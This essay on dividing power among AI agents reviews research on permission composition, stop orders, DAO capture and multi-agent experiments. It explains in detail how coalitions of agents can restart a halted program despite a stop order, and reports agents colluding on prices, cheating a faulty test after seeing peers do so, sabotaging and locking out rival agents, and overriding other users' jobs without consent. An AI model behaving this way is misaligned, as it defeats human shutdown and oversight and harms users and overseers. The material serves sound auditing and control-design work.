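In 1788 James Madison, who helped draft the US Constitution, warned of a "gradual concentration of the several powers in the same department". His remedy was to give the people in each branch the means and personal motives to resist the others. Members of a legislature might resist a president because they owe their seats to different voters, want to protect their own authority and have their own sources of information. If one ministry owns three AI agents and assigns them different roles, those roles may be the only difference between them.

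Job descriptions can be misleading even about what agents are able to do. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studied three programming agents in 13 configurations. For each of 599 possible outcomes, such as deleting a file, it worked out the smallest number of participants needed to bring it about. With OpenAI's Codex set to ask for approval, the main agent could achieve 53% of the available outcomes alone, rising to 100% with full access.

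In another product, OpenCode, the main agent could hand work to several helpers with different roles. Each helper, even one meant only to explore code, could do everything the main agent could, so adding helpers gave the same power to more agents. As Chen and colleagues put it, "More agents do not by themselves mean more checks." Adding a reviewing model to Google's Gemini CLI in its default mode, however, raised the average number of participants needed from 1.86 to 2.84.

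Their measure counts a reviewer as a separate participant even if it approves everything, but a required approval is a weak check if the reviewer has no reason to refuse. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes a further weakness, that agents can approve one another's requests in turn.

In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects agents that draft laws and agents that judge cases to run on a few leading models. Kolt warns of a "legal monoculture", in which the agents share a model's values and blind spots. If an agent drafting a rule misses a conflict of interest, an agent running on the same model may miss it too when judging a payment under that rule. Kolt is predicting how the market will develop, and doesn't measure how often such agents would make the same mistakes.

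*Agoran* (2025), a design for a marketplace in future 6G mobile networks, also has three branches, but its judge is a language model. The judge looks for signs of collusion and other abuse, and can fine an agent by temporarily reducing its influence. It relies on rules that the legislative branch maintains, so whoever controls those rules largely decides what counts as an offence. AgentCity's human judges are slower, but they can have their own careers, reputations and consciences.

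Copying Madison's remedy literally would be dangerous. It relies partly on ambition, and an agent that wanted to protect and extend its own authority would be exactly what AI safety researchers worry about. It would be safer for the conflicting interests to belong to the people and institutions behind the agents. AgentCity does some of this by making owners risk their own money. The ministry's judging agent could get its independence from several sources:

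| Source of independence | How to arrange it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Different developer | Another company supplies the judging agent's model | The two companies' models make similar mistakes |
| Different owner | The audit office owns and runs the judging agent | The audit office depends on the ministry for money |
| Separate appointment | Parliament chooses the model and its instructions | The minister's party controls parliament |
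| Secure position | Replacing the model or its instructions needs outside consent | A bad judge is hard to remove |
| Separate information | The bank sends its records directly to the judging agent | The records don't show why a payment was made |

A secure position matters more for an AI judge than for a human one. A minister who dislikes a human judge may have to wait years for a vacancy, but an administrator could change an agent's instructions in a minute. The agent would keep its title and role, so outsiders might not realise that the ministry had in effect appointed a new judge.

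### Who can change the constitution?

AgentCity divides power carefully among its branches, but its Override Panel can both judge disputes and amend the constitution. Courts in many countries can strike down a law but can't formally amend the constitution they apply.

Ruan and Zhang accept that their system has no defence if the panel is compromised and most of the agents are hostile, and conclude that at least one branch must stay honest. This may be too optimistic, because a captured panel could create the hostile majority itself. For example, it could raise the deposit until small owners had to leave, and lower the share of agents that must vote.

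Requiring panel members to risk their own deposits is meant to make bribery too expensive. Suppose a project is worth €700,000 and each of seven members deposits €100,000. By the proposed formula, a briber would have to cover the deposits of five members, or €500,000. That deters anyone who could steal less than €500,000, but someone who could take the whole €700,000 would still profit. Control of the constitution could be worth far more than any one project. The formula also doesn't account for a minister who can appoint the panel's members instead of bribing them.

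The rule-making branch has a different weakness. Each agent has one vote, so an owner with many agents has many votes. In a network of 200 agents, a vote is valid if at least 120 take part. If only 120 do, an owner with 61 agents, just over 30% of the total, can decide the result. The deposit for each agent makes this expensive, but a large company might easily afford it.

Ruan's earlier design puts even more power in one place. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members make decisions by voting through software on a blockchain, sits at the top. Ruan calls it the "Supreme Court" of the agent economy, but it also writes the constitution, manages a common fund and can expel members from the whole network. A member's voting power depends on their reputation, how many tokens they have locked up and for how long. A group with enough votes could therefore rewrite the rules, judge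 its opponents under them and expel those opponents before the next vote.

Existing DAOs show how easily voting power can concentrate. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines 48 large DAOs and cites earlier research in which three voters often held most of the votes cast. It finds that measures meant to improve security or participation can increase this concentration. For example, some DAOs require members to register before voting, and in 32 of the 36 that do, less than half of the eligible tokens were registered.

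Low turnout makes control cheaper. Typically only about 5% of a DAO's circulating tokens are used in a vote, according to *Concave is the New Linear* (2026), so a little over 2.5% can be enough to win. An attacker may not even need to own the tokens for long. *Governance Risks in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* (2026) describes one who borrowed about $1 billion to gain voting power and approve a malicious proposal. Ruan's rule about locking up tokens would make such borrowing harder, but it would also strengthen members who have long held large stakes.

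Giving large holders fewer votes per token doesn't limit their power if they can pretend to be many people. Suppose a member's votes equal the square root of their tokens. Someone with 10,000 tokens has 100 votes, but if they split the tokens evenly among 100 false identities, each identity has 10 votes, for a total of 1,000. Verifying identities would prevent this, provided the body that does it is independent too.

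The ministry could enforce the same division without a blockchain. Ruan acknowledges that ordinary databases and access controls are enough when one organisation owns all the agents. The division would limit the minister only if outside bodies held the power to amend the rules, and the amendment procedure would need the same protection as the rules themselves. Suppose parliament and the audit office must both agree before the ministry can pay a minister's relatives, but the minister alone can edit the list of bodies that must agree. The minister can then remove them from the list and approve the payment.

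## Do limits on each agent add up to a limit on the network?

An auditor could check the ministry's agents one at a time, confirm that each had only the permissions its task required, and still miss a payment that two of them could make together. Sahoo and Shenk analyse a network with this kind of weakness, in which five agents run a government's computing infrastructure. The civilian leadership has lawfully stopped one dangerous program, but it starts again even though every agent follows its own rules.

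### Five agents and an order to stop

The analysis is set in national defence and begins just after the program has stopped. During an emergency, four offices have each approved one extra power for a sensible purpose. The executive has issued a new command roster. The cloud operator lets its scheduling agent decide which programs have priority. The identity team has made temporary permissions renewable, and the cyber command lets its agent flag suspicious officials without human approval.

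| Agent | What it may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Planning agent | Mark a program as critical | New roster |
| Scheduling agent | Mark a program as critical | Self-set priorities |
| Scheduling agent | Create a standby copy of a program | Self-set priorities, renewable permissions, program already critical |
| Cyber-defence agent | Flag an official who is not on the roster | New roster, flagging without approval |
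| Identity agent | End a flagged official's access | Official already flagged |
| Identity agent | Extend an emergency role | Renewable permissions |
| Continuity agent | Restart a critical program | The stop order is void, or there is a copy that the order doesn't cover |

The continuity agent does a common job. Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs on many computers, also restarts stopped programs that it is configured to keep running.

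The stop order has three weaknesses. It becomes void if the cyber-defence agent flags the official who issued it. It covers only the copies of the program that were on the register at the time. After the order becomes void, the record that officials consult still shows it as accepted.

### Two routes to a restart

The program can start again through a new copy:

1. The scheduling agent marks the stopped program as critical.
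2. It creates a standby copy. The stop order doesn't cover this copy, because the copy is newer than the order.
3. The continuity agent finds a critical program with an available copy and starts the copy.

The original program can also restart if the order loses its force:

1. The planning agent marks the program as critical.
2. The cyber-defence agent flags the official who issued the order, because that official is not on the emergency roster. The order is now void.
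3. The continuity agent finds a critical program with no valid order against it and restarts it.

In both cases the program is still listed as under a stop order in the officials' record. No agent has to intend this result or know what the others are doing. A monitor that checked each action against that agent's rules would approve every action.

### Counting the dangerous combinations

A coalition is any set of one or more agents, considered for what their permissions together allow, whether or not the agents intend it. Five agents can form 2⁵ − 1 = 31 coalitions. The first route needs only the scheduling and continuity agents. Any or none of the other three can join them, so 2³ = 8 coalitions can restart the program this way. The second route needs the planning, cyber-defence and continuity agents. Coalitions that also include the scheduling agent are already counted, so this route adds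 only two, one with the identity agent and one without it. In total, 10 of the 31 coalitions can restart the program.

No single agent can do so from this starting point. An auditor who tested each agent alone would find only that the identity agent can extend an emergency role after the emergency ends, which is a smaller fault.

The emergency powers follow the same pattern. No single power makes a restart possible, but the government would allow one by granting both self-set priorities and renewable permissions, or both the new roster and flagging without approval. The government can grant the four powers in 16 combinations, including none of them, and 7 of these allow a restart (the two pairs, the four sets of three, and the full set). Different offices propose the two powers in each pair, so every office could review its own proposal carefully and find nothing wrong.

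Permissions that matter only in combination are common in ordinary work. *Safety is Non-Compositional* examined 900 recorded tasks in which AI systems used several tools, and found that 42.6% included a step that needed two or more abilities at once. Most such steps are harmless, as when a travel agent needs both a flight and a hotel before it can issue an itinerary. A companion paper, *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (2026), describes an unsafe combination of a billing agent and a payment agent in a telecoms company's customer service.

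### When dividing permissions helps

The conditions in the five-agent network depend on the situation, not on which agent acts. For example, the continuity agent checks whether the program is critical, but not who marked it. Sahoo and Shenk point out that a single agent with all of a coalition's permissions could therefore reach exactly the same situations as the coalition. Which situations can be reached depends only on the union of the permissions, however the designers divide them.

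This result weakens the case for replacing one powerful agent with several limited ones. As with the ministry's four agents, dividing power among agents limits what a fraudster can do by tricking one of them, but not what a person who directs them all can do.

Dividing permissions starts to matter when a rule depends on who acts. Under separation of duty, for example, no single party may take both of two specified steps in a sensitive action. Suppose the scheduling agent could not copy a program it had marked as critical. It could then no longer restart the stopped program with only the continuity agent's help, because a third agent would have to mark it as critical. The smallest dangerous coalition would grow from two agents to three, and the number of dangerous coalitions would fall from ten to eight.

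The rule makes an accidental restart less likely, but eight coalitions can still cause one. Sahoo and Shenk likewise warn that separation of duty raises the number of agents needed but does not by itself make a network safe.

Software can also block combinations of actions directly. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that records what agents have done during a session and checks each new request against that history. For example, an agent may be allowed to read confidential files and to send email outside the company, but once it has read a confidential file, the system won't let it send the email. When an agent hands work to another, the second agent inherits these prohibitions and can't remove them.

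Muruaga tested the system by inserting harmful actions directly into the agents' work, so the result did not depend on whether a model would have resisted the attack. In the four AgentDojo settings, 75% to 100% of attempts to steal data succeeded without the system, and none succeeded with it. The system also reduced the agents' useful work, lowering their scores by 8.6 percentage points in one set-up and 13.9 in another.

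Muruaga's proof that no prohibited combination can occur depends on two conditions. The system must check requests one at a time, because two agents could otherwise each take half of a prohibited combination at the same moment. The list of prohibited combinations must also be complete. In the five-agent network, someone would have had to foresee that marking, copying and restarting a program could defeat a stop order.

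### What earlier episodes leave behind

So far the program has had no critical mark, no standby copy and no flag against the official when the stop takes effect. Real networks rarely start so clean. The cyber-defence agent may have flagged the official during a routine check months earlier, and nobody may have removed the flag. Sahoo and Shenk consider six possible starting situations:

| Situation just after the stop | Smallest coalitions that can restart the program |
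|---|---|
| Nothing left over | Scheduling and continuity, or planning, cyber-defence and continuity |
| Official already flagged | Planning and continuity, or scheduling and continuity |
| Program already critical | Cyber-defence and continuity, or scheduling and continuity |
| Program critical, and the official flagged, a copy available, or both | Continuity alone |

The last row covers three of the six situations. In each, the continuity agent can restart the program without help, even though it looked harmless when tested alone.

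They prove a general result about such leftovers. Call the set of facts that are true at the start s, and let n(s) be the smallest number of permissions needed to restart the program. If s′ contains every fact in s and perhaps some others, then

n(s′) ≤ n(s)

This holds because agents in the basic model can only add facts, such as a mark, a flag or a copy. Their actions may require certain facts to be true, but never require one to be false. Any series of steps that works from s will therefore also work from s′. The extra facts in s′ never make a restart harder, and they can make it easier because the agents can skip steps whose results already exist.

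This affects where a limit should go. Starting with nothing left over, a restart takes three permissions: one of the two for marking a program, then either the one for copying it or the one for flagging the official, and then the permission to restart. Removing both marking permissions would block every restart from that position, but would achieve nothing if the program were already critical. The only way to block a restart from all six situations by removing permissions is to remove the permission to restart.

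The same applies to the ministry. Suppose an auditor prevents every agent from adding suppliers to the approved list during an investigation. If a false supplier is already on the list, this precaution comes too late, and the auditor needs to block the payment instead.

Records left over from earlier sessions also limit what can be learned from a single session. A flag from last month's session can help to void this month's order, but Muruaga assumes that an attacker can't act across sessions. Sahoo and Shenk recommend a defined type and an expiry date for any record that one episode passes to the next.

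### Seeing the program and stopping it again

Officials can issue the order again, but to succeed they need to discover that the program is running, get the network to accept the order, halt every copy, and prevent another restart. Different safeguards help with different steps.

**Independent evidence** comes from monitors that the agents don't control. Officials can use it to see what is running instead of relying on the order record, and to send a new order to copies that were not on the register. But if the cyber-defence agent has flagged the official, the identity agent can end the official's access before the new order goes out, a lockout that takes four agents.

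**Independent recovery access** solves that problem by giving officials a way to log in that the identity agent can't block. It is useless on its own, because officials who see only the old record have no reason to use it.

With both safeguards, officials can always see and stop the program, but the scheduling and continuity agents can always restart it, so the cycle could continue indefinitely. Neither safeguard blocks any legitimate work in the model, although separate monitors cost money and a separate login is a new target for attackers.

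Emergency roles that expire unless someone other than the agents renews them fix the fault in the identity agent. They do not block either route to a restart, because both can be completed before the emergency ends.

Another safeguard is to remove the agents' permission to mark programs as critical. This works only if the program isn't already critical, and it means a person has to approve priority for each new defence program.

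### Keeping it stopped

A **terminal stop** is an order that no agent can cancel or reinterpret. Officials record it somewhere the agents can't write to. It stays in force even if its issuer is flagged, and it also applies to later copies of the program. In the model, it prevents a restart from any of the six starting situations, as long as the network enforces it perfectly.

Another of Sahoo and Shenk's examples shows how far the order needs to reach. Officials halt a program, and someone may then introduce a copy of it under a new name. Meanwhile, two legitimate programs crash and need the continuity agent to restart them, but the network has a record of where only one of them came from.

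| What officials do besides halting the program | Original program | Copy with a recorded origin | Copy with no recorded origin | Legitimate programs that recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Runs again | Runs | Runs | Both |
| Change the settings so that it should not be running | Stays stopped | Runs | Runs | Both |
| Also ban every recorded copy | Stays stopped | Blocked | Runs | Both |
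| Also ban programs with no recorded origin | Stays stopped | Blocked | Blocked | Only the one with a recorded origin |
| Instead, cancel the continuity agent's permissions | Stays stopped | Blocked | Blocked | Neither |

As the first row shows, a simple off switch can fail because the continuity agent detects that the program should be running and restarts it. Each stricter measure closes a gap, but the strictest ones also stop programs that the government needs.

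A terminal stop can fail in other ways. The continuity agent may read an outdated list of stopped programs, or it may be unable to reach the list and restart the program anyway. The agent should therefore refuse any restart it can't confirm is allowed. Sahoo and Shenk check six control requirements, and no coalition in the model can defeat any of them when this rule is combined with bounded emergency roles and the bans on copies and on programs of unknown origin. This holds for all six starting situations and all 16 combinations of four possible failures. The result depends on accurate records, since a copy registered under a false origin would escape the ban.

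Refusing unconfirmed restarts can delay legitimate programs, and no design can fully remove this problem. Suppose a legitimate defence program crashes while the list is unavailable and must be running again within two rounds of the model's clock. If the continuity agent can tell without the list that this is not the stopped program, it can restart the program at once. If it can't tell, and the list stays unavailable for two rounds or more, the agent must either miss the deadline or risk restarting the program that officials stopped.

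Cancelling the continuity agent's permissions avoids this dilemma by stopping all its restarts, but one halt is enough only if officials cancel the permissions first. If they halt the program first, it can restart before they cancel the permissions. They then have to halt it a second time, after which it stays stopped.

Cancelling one permission may also leave the same access available through another. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a method that lets people keep using a shared agent as long as at least one independent chain of authorisation remains valid. This protects legitimate users when an official withdraws someone else's permission. But in an emergency, officials would need to find and cancel every remaining chain to cut off access.

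### Stopping real networks

Sahoo and Shenk leave out some drastic remedies, such as cutting the power or having the cloud company shut the program down. These could restore control in cases their model counts as failures, but they may be incomplete. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six places where someone can halt an agent system: the AI model, the agent's connections to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the computer chips and the power supply. Halting a system at any one of them can leave some of its activity or effects in place. If the company behind the AI model stops it from answering, instructions the model has already issued may still be carried out. If a deployer shuts down a server, the agent's program can start on another. Cutting the power may destroy the logs and does not reverse payments already made.

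Different companies usually control these places, so stopping the whole system may require several of them to act together. The law does little to arrange this. Perez surveyed forty laws, policies and other instruments on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None of the forty provides for stopping a system at several places at once.

Even the stop controls in ordinary agent software can fail. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested the functions that pause, cancel or time out an agent's work in several popular frameworks. In some cases, an action took effect after the software had reported the work as cancelled or timed out. In others, an agent that resumed after a pause repeated an action it had already taken. The tests used no AI model, so these faults came from the surrounding software. In the ministry, an official might cancel a payment and see the cancellation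 confirmed, but the money would still be sent.

### How much the model proves

Sahoo and Shenk derived all their results by hand, without writing code or running experiments. They say the next step is for others to reproduce the results by computer. The agents in their model follow fixed rules and don't learn, plan or resist being stopped. They influence one another only through the facts they record. The model therefore shows what a set of permissions makes possible, but experiments are needed to find out how real agents behave together.

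Of the two routes to a restart, the one that uses a new copy is more realistic because it relies on a documented feature of software such as Kubernetes. The one that uses a flag depends on the assumption that suspicion about an official cancels orders the official has already given. The closest documented parallel is a digital signature that stops being accepted after someone revokes the signer's credentials, which trusted time stamps can prevent. Removing the flag rule would close only the second route.

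The model also doesn't represent time, except in the example with a deadline, so it can't show whether officials would regain control quickly enough. It makes no predictions about politics either. A program that restarts against orders is a failure of control over computers, but Sahoo and Shenk stress that a coup would also need people, including officials and commanders who chose to go along with it.

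### What an auditor should check

The practical lesson is that governments grant permissions to one agent at a time but have to check them for the network as a whole. Drawing on Sahoo and Shenk's requirements, an auditor of such a network would:

- list every agent, permission and shared data store, along with any access that suppliers keep for technical support, and compare the list with what is actually running
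- review all the emergency powers as one package, whichever offices proposed them
- test the network with old flags, copies and priorities still in place
- confirm that the monitors and the recovery login don't depend on the same identity system, network or supplier as the agents
- stop a program in a drill, search for surviving copies and scheduled tasks, and check later that it has stayed stopped
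- see whether officials under time pressure can work out who has the authority to give the order

The auditor could find the dangerous coalitions by having a computer test every possible coalition. Five agents can form 31 coalitions, but twenty can form 1,048,575 and fifty can form more than 10¹⁵. Testing each coalition from six starting situations, with 16 combinations of failures for each situation, would multiply the work by 96.

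An auditor who only wants to know whether any danger exists can test all the agents together, because a larger coalition can do everything that a smaller one can. If the whole network can't restart the program, no part of it can. In most useful networks, however, the agents together probably can do something harmful, and the auditor then needs to know which of them are responsible.

One way to organise the answer is to list only the minimal dangerous coalitions, which stop being dangerous if any member leaves. *Safety is Non-Compositional* proves that a coalition is unsafe exactly when its combined abilities include one of the minimal unsafe sets. Once the list exists, checking a new coalition is quick. The paper also classes testing whether a single set is minimal as a problem with no known fast solution, but by its own method the test needs only one quick calculation for the whole set and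 one more with each member removed in turn.

However, the list of minimal coalitions can be enormous. Suppose a harmful result takes thirty steps, and each step has its own pair of agents, either of which can carry it out. This network of only sixty agents has 2³⁰ minimal coalitions, which is more than a billion.

For large networks, Sahoo and Shenk suggest starting with all the agents and removing one at a time, leaving each one out if the failure can still occur without it. This takes far fewer tests, but it finds only one minimal coalition, which may not be the smallest. In the five-agent network, an auditor who removed the identity agent and then the scheduling agent would be left with the planning, cyber-defence and continuity agents. The auditor might then fix the flag rule and never discover that the scheduling and continuity agents could restart the program alone.

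## What happens in experiments when agents are put together?

Even if an auditor finds that two agents could restart a stopped program together, the auditor may not know whether they would. Developers mostly train and test models one at a time, and good behaviour doesn't always carry over to a group. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams in a simulated consultancy and software company. The teams achieved more of the business goals but behaved less ethically.

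In *Aligning AI Teams*, Jones (2026) looked for the cause of the gap using consulting tasks and two software projects, including a tool for triaging patients with sepsis. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole product was safe, and more likely to ignore a problem, explain it away or leave it to someone else. More capable models did not clearly do better. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another.

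Dividing a payment among four agents at the ministry should give four chances to notice a false contract, but it may produce less scrutiny than one agent doing everything if each agent leaves the checking to the others. Letting the agents criticise one another's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. Jones found that making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole product did, as did having a coordinator publish a list of safety requirements. Both remedies depend on whoever sets up the team wanting a safe result.

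### Sellers that stop competing

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents played sellers in a pricing game. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In such a game, known as Bertrand competition, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so sellers have a reason to undercut one another until little profit is left.

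When the agents had a private channel, they colluded. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using the public list of offers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes cases outside the laboratory in which agents also coordinated through channels that nobody intended.

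Anthropic doesn't name the models in the pricing game or give the number of games, so the result shows that agents can collude but not how often they do. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes two earlier studies that make the result more believable. In one, simple learning algorithms learned to keep prices high without communicating. The other found the same with language models, and small changes to the wording of their instructions changed how far prices rose.

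Agents may coordinate easily because copies of a model tend to make the same choices. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents building a computer game gave their branch of the code the same name. A group can also develop habits that none of its members has alone. Baronchelli and colleagues rewarded agents for choosing the same name as a partner. Whole populations came to favour one name strongly even when no individual agent preferred it, which an auditor testing the agents separately would have missed.

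Price-fixing is a modest form of concentrated power, since buyers can't escape a price that every seller charges. The agents' owners receive the profits, though they may never have asked for collusion or known about it. If Alba's and Brio's agents both learned to bid just under the ministry's €500,000 limit, the ministry would overpay, and no log would contain an agreement between the companies.

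### A written ban and an enforced one

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether a rule against collusion works better when software outside the agents enforces it. In *Institutional AI* (2026), two agents run firms that sell the same two goods. Each firm decides how much of each good to make, and the total quantity sets the price.

The experiment builds on an earlier study in which the price was 100 − Q/2, and each firm could make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50. With those figures, both firms do best if each drops the good that costs it more:

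| | Both firms sell both goods | Each firm sells only its cheaper good |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold of each good | 73 | 60 |
| Price of each good | 63 | 70 |
| Each firm's profit in a round | 1,444 | 1,800 |

The left-hand column is the competitive benchmark, in which neither firm could gain by changing its own output alone. Customers pay more and buy less when the firms divide the market.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three arrangements. In the first, the agents simply pursued profit. In the second, their instructions included a written "constitution" that prohibited collusion. This was only text in a prompt, unlike the document Anthropic uses to train Claude. In the third, the researchers added a **governance graph**, a public rulebook that lists each firm's possible standings, such as "active", "warned", "fined" and "suspended", and the permitted moves between them. Enforcement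 worked like this:

1. Ordinary software watched the public sales figures for signs of collusion, such as firms changing output together or each specialising in one good.
2. When it found enough evidence, it opened a case.
3. A second program could then apply only the penalties in the rulebook. It could issue a warning, take 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, or suspend the firm from the market for a few rounds.
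4. Firms that returned to competition could earn credits to reduce their fines.
5. Both firms received a notice of their standing every round.

The penalties work if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain from colluding:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here p is the chance of a penalty, S is its size and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion. In the example above, collusion earns each firm an extra 356 a round. A fine of 35% of its profit would cost a firm 630, so competing would pay better only if the chance of the fine were at least 56%. If the fine were 100% of profit, a 20% chance would be enough.

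The researchers scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), according to how far the firms divided the market compared with the competitive benchmark. A complete division, as in the right-hand column, would count as severe. They ran each arrangement 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three fast and inexpensive models from 2025:

| Arrangement | Average score | Runs with severe collusion | Average total profit |
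|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% | 79,829 |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% | 76,711 |
| Governance graph | 1.82 | 5.6% | 66,815 |

The written ban had almost no effect on collusion overall, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The governance graph reduced collusion for every model and every pair of models. The threat of penalties was not enough, since the software had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

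The design of the comparison favours the governance graph in two ways. The software penalised firms for concentration and specialisation, which were also the researchers' measures of collusion, so agents could have lowered their scores without competing harder on price. Agents under the graph also received a new notice every round, while the written ban never changed, so some of the improvement may have come from the reminders rather than the fines.

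Most of the penalties were also not strictly architectural constraints, because an agent could pay the fine and keep colluding. Only a suspension prevented it from selling. The experiment supports enforcement outside the agents, but it is weaker evidence about hard limits such as the ministry's payment codes.

Pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as identical pairs, although Drexler had hoped that differences in training would make it hard for AI systems to conspire. The two firms in this market had a strong common interest in high prices. A pair of agents reviewing payments might have less to gain from colluding, particularly if their owners had opposed interests.

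Agents can start breaking a clear instruction after they see a colleague break it successfully. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) reports a study by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School in which programming agents had a faulty automatic test and instructions not to cheat it. In one experiment, 94% of the agents that saw a colleague's accepted shortcut broke the rule themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when a reviewing AI rejected almost every improper solution, 59 of 172 agents cheated. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted shortcut.

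### Three agents with conflicting orders

Agents can collude only if their goals are compatible. Anthropic also studied agents whose goals conflict. It set three copies of the same model to work on the same program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. Anthropic watched each run for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each of several Claude models.

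With every model tested, the agents began sabotaging one another. They quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them deliberately. They disguised their own programs as someone else's, disabled the other agents' accounts, and wrote programs that repeatedly found and shut down their rivals' work.

How the conflict ended depended on the model. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, in which the agents often cleaned up malicious code and asked a human to decide. But the more capable Mythos models could be quicker to use force, and in some runs one agent locked out the others before relenting.

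The lockouts depended on permissions as much as on motives. Anthropic quotes an agent considering using its administrator access to remove its rivals' access. If each agent could have changed only its own copy of the program, none could have won by locking out the others. In the ministry, two officials might give conflicting orders about the same payments. If both their agents had administrator rights, the official with the more aggressive agent could win.

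Some of the peaceful endings also shifted power, because the agents settled a dispute between their users by rules of their own. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the three languages. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents accepted the result and gave up their assigned tasks.

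The experiment was designed to produce conflict, and each agent was trying to complete an ordinary programming job. It shows how readily some models will seize control of a shared system to finish a task, but not that they want control for its own sake.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

Most people whose agents meet will have goals that conflict only in part. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, built four simulated environments in which several users share something limited:

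- **Research computing.** Between four and sixteen researchers share a budget for overnight AI work that is too small for all their jobs.
- **A merge queue.** Four programmers each want a repair added to shared software before a deadline, but there is time to test only some of the repairs.
- **A clinic.** Urgent patients need appointments on a day that is already full, so the clinic has to move someone else's routine visit.
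- **Personal assistants.** Four to sixteen people share a food order or a trip, and one of them makes a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish.

In each environment, they compared a single agent serving everyone with a team in which each user had an agent. Depending on the environment, they tested as many as five models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max. The figures below are for Opus 5, with team members able to send messages:

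| Environment | What the score measures | One shared agent | One agent each | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | A team lead |
| Merge queue | Value of repairs added, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | A stated order of priority |
| Clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% | Stricter booking instructions |
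| Personal assistants | Runs that respected the user's request | About twice the team's rate | About half the shared agent's rate | A block on ordering before reading messages |

In research computing, larger teams did worse partly because many agents never acted. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

Other agents did too much, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent. The GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times a run, while Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. A Claude model judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human judgements.

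Runs with these takeovers usually produced more value than runs of the same scenario without them. This is a problem for efforts to limit power, because an owner who looks only at total output may prefer the model that overrides other people's agents. Opus 5 divided the benefits more evenly among users than Sonnet 5 or the GPT models did.

Similarly, the shared agent's advantage gives a company or ministry that wants the best result a reason to assign everyone's work to one agent. That would create the single point of control that proponents of bounded networks want to avoid.

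The remedies show that a team can often recover without going that far. In research computing, the researchers added a lead with no jobs of its own to the Claude teams. Some leads held the only tools for changing jobs, while others could only give advice. Both kinds improved the results. When the researchers told the lead to rank jobs by value, the teams of four and eight outperformed the single shared agent. So a coordinator can help without having power over the other agents' work, at least when they are willing to follow its advice.

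In the merge queue, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead when they knew which repairs mattered most. In the clinic, stricter instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the shared agent's. Written instructions worked here but failed against price-fixing, probably because the clinic's agents lost nothing by following them. The instructions explained how to do what the patients already wanted, whereas profit-seeking firms had to give up profit to obey the ban on collusion.

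The personal assistants needed a hard limit. In nearly every run, the user's request had been sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before the message reached it. The researchers took runs that had failed and tried them again:

| Change to the failed runs | Opus 5 respected the request | Sonnet 5 respected the request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
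| Software blocks the order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

Giving one agent the exclusive right to order made almost no difference, but making it read what others had written helped a great deal. The same kind of check could stop the ministry's paying agent from sending money before it has read an objection from the audit office, though the check can't make the agent agree.

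The stakes in these simulations were low, and no user was trying to dominate the others. The fixes also depended on someone with the authority to appoint a lead or change the shared software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes networks under one organisation, networks whose members accept common rules, and open networks with no central authority. Nobody can impose a lead on every agent on the open internet the way a ministry can on its own agents.

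Anthropic's *The political economy of multi-agent governance* (2026) examines five classic failures of groups: overuse of shared resources, a growing mass of rules, poor coordination, free riding, and information cascades, in which members copy earlier choices instead of using their own information. Anthropic had seen four of these in its own internal networks, some with thousands of agents. It recreated failures in controlled experiments to test remedies from political economy, including changes to rules, procedures and incentives. It expects such remedies to help with some of the problems, at least in the short run, and considers its findings so far an early hint.

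### When the important facts are scattered

Agents that each see only part of a task may not notice that the whole task is illegitimate, as with the list of newspapers whose grants the minister wanted to stop. Letting them talk to each other might help. Anthropic tested a version of this with groups of four agents choosing between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while the facts that favoured the better one were divided among them. The group could choose well only if its members shared what they knew and took one another seriously.

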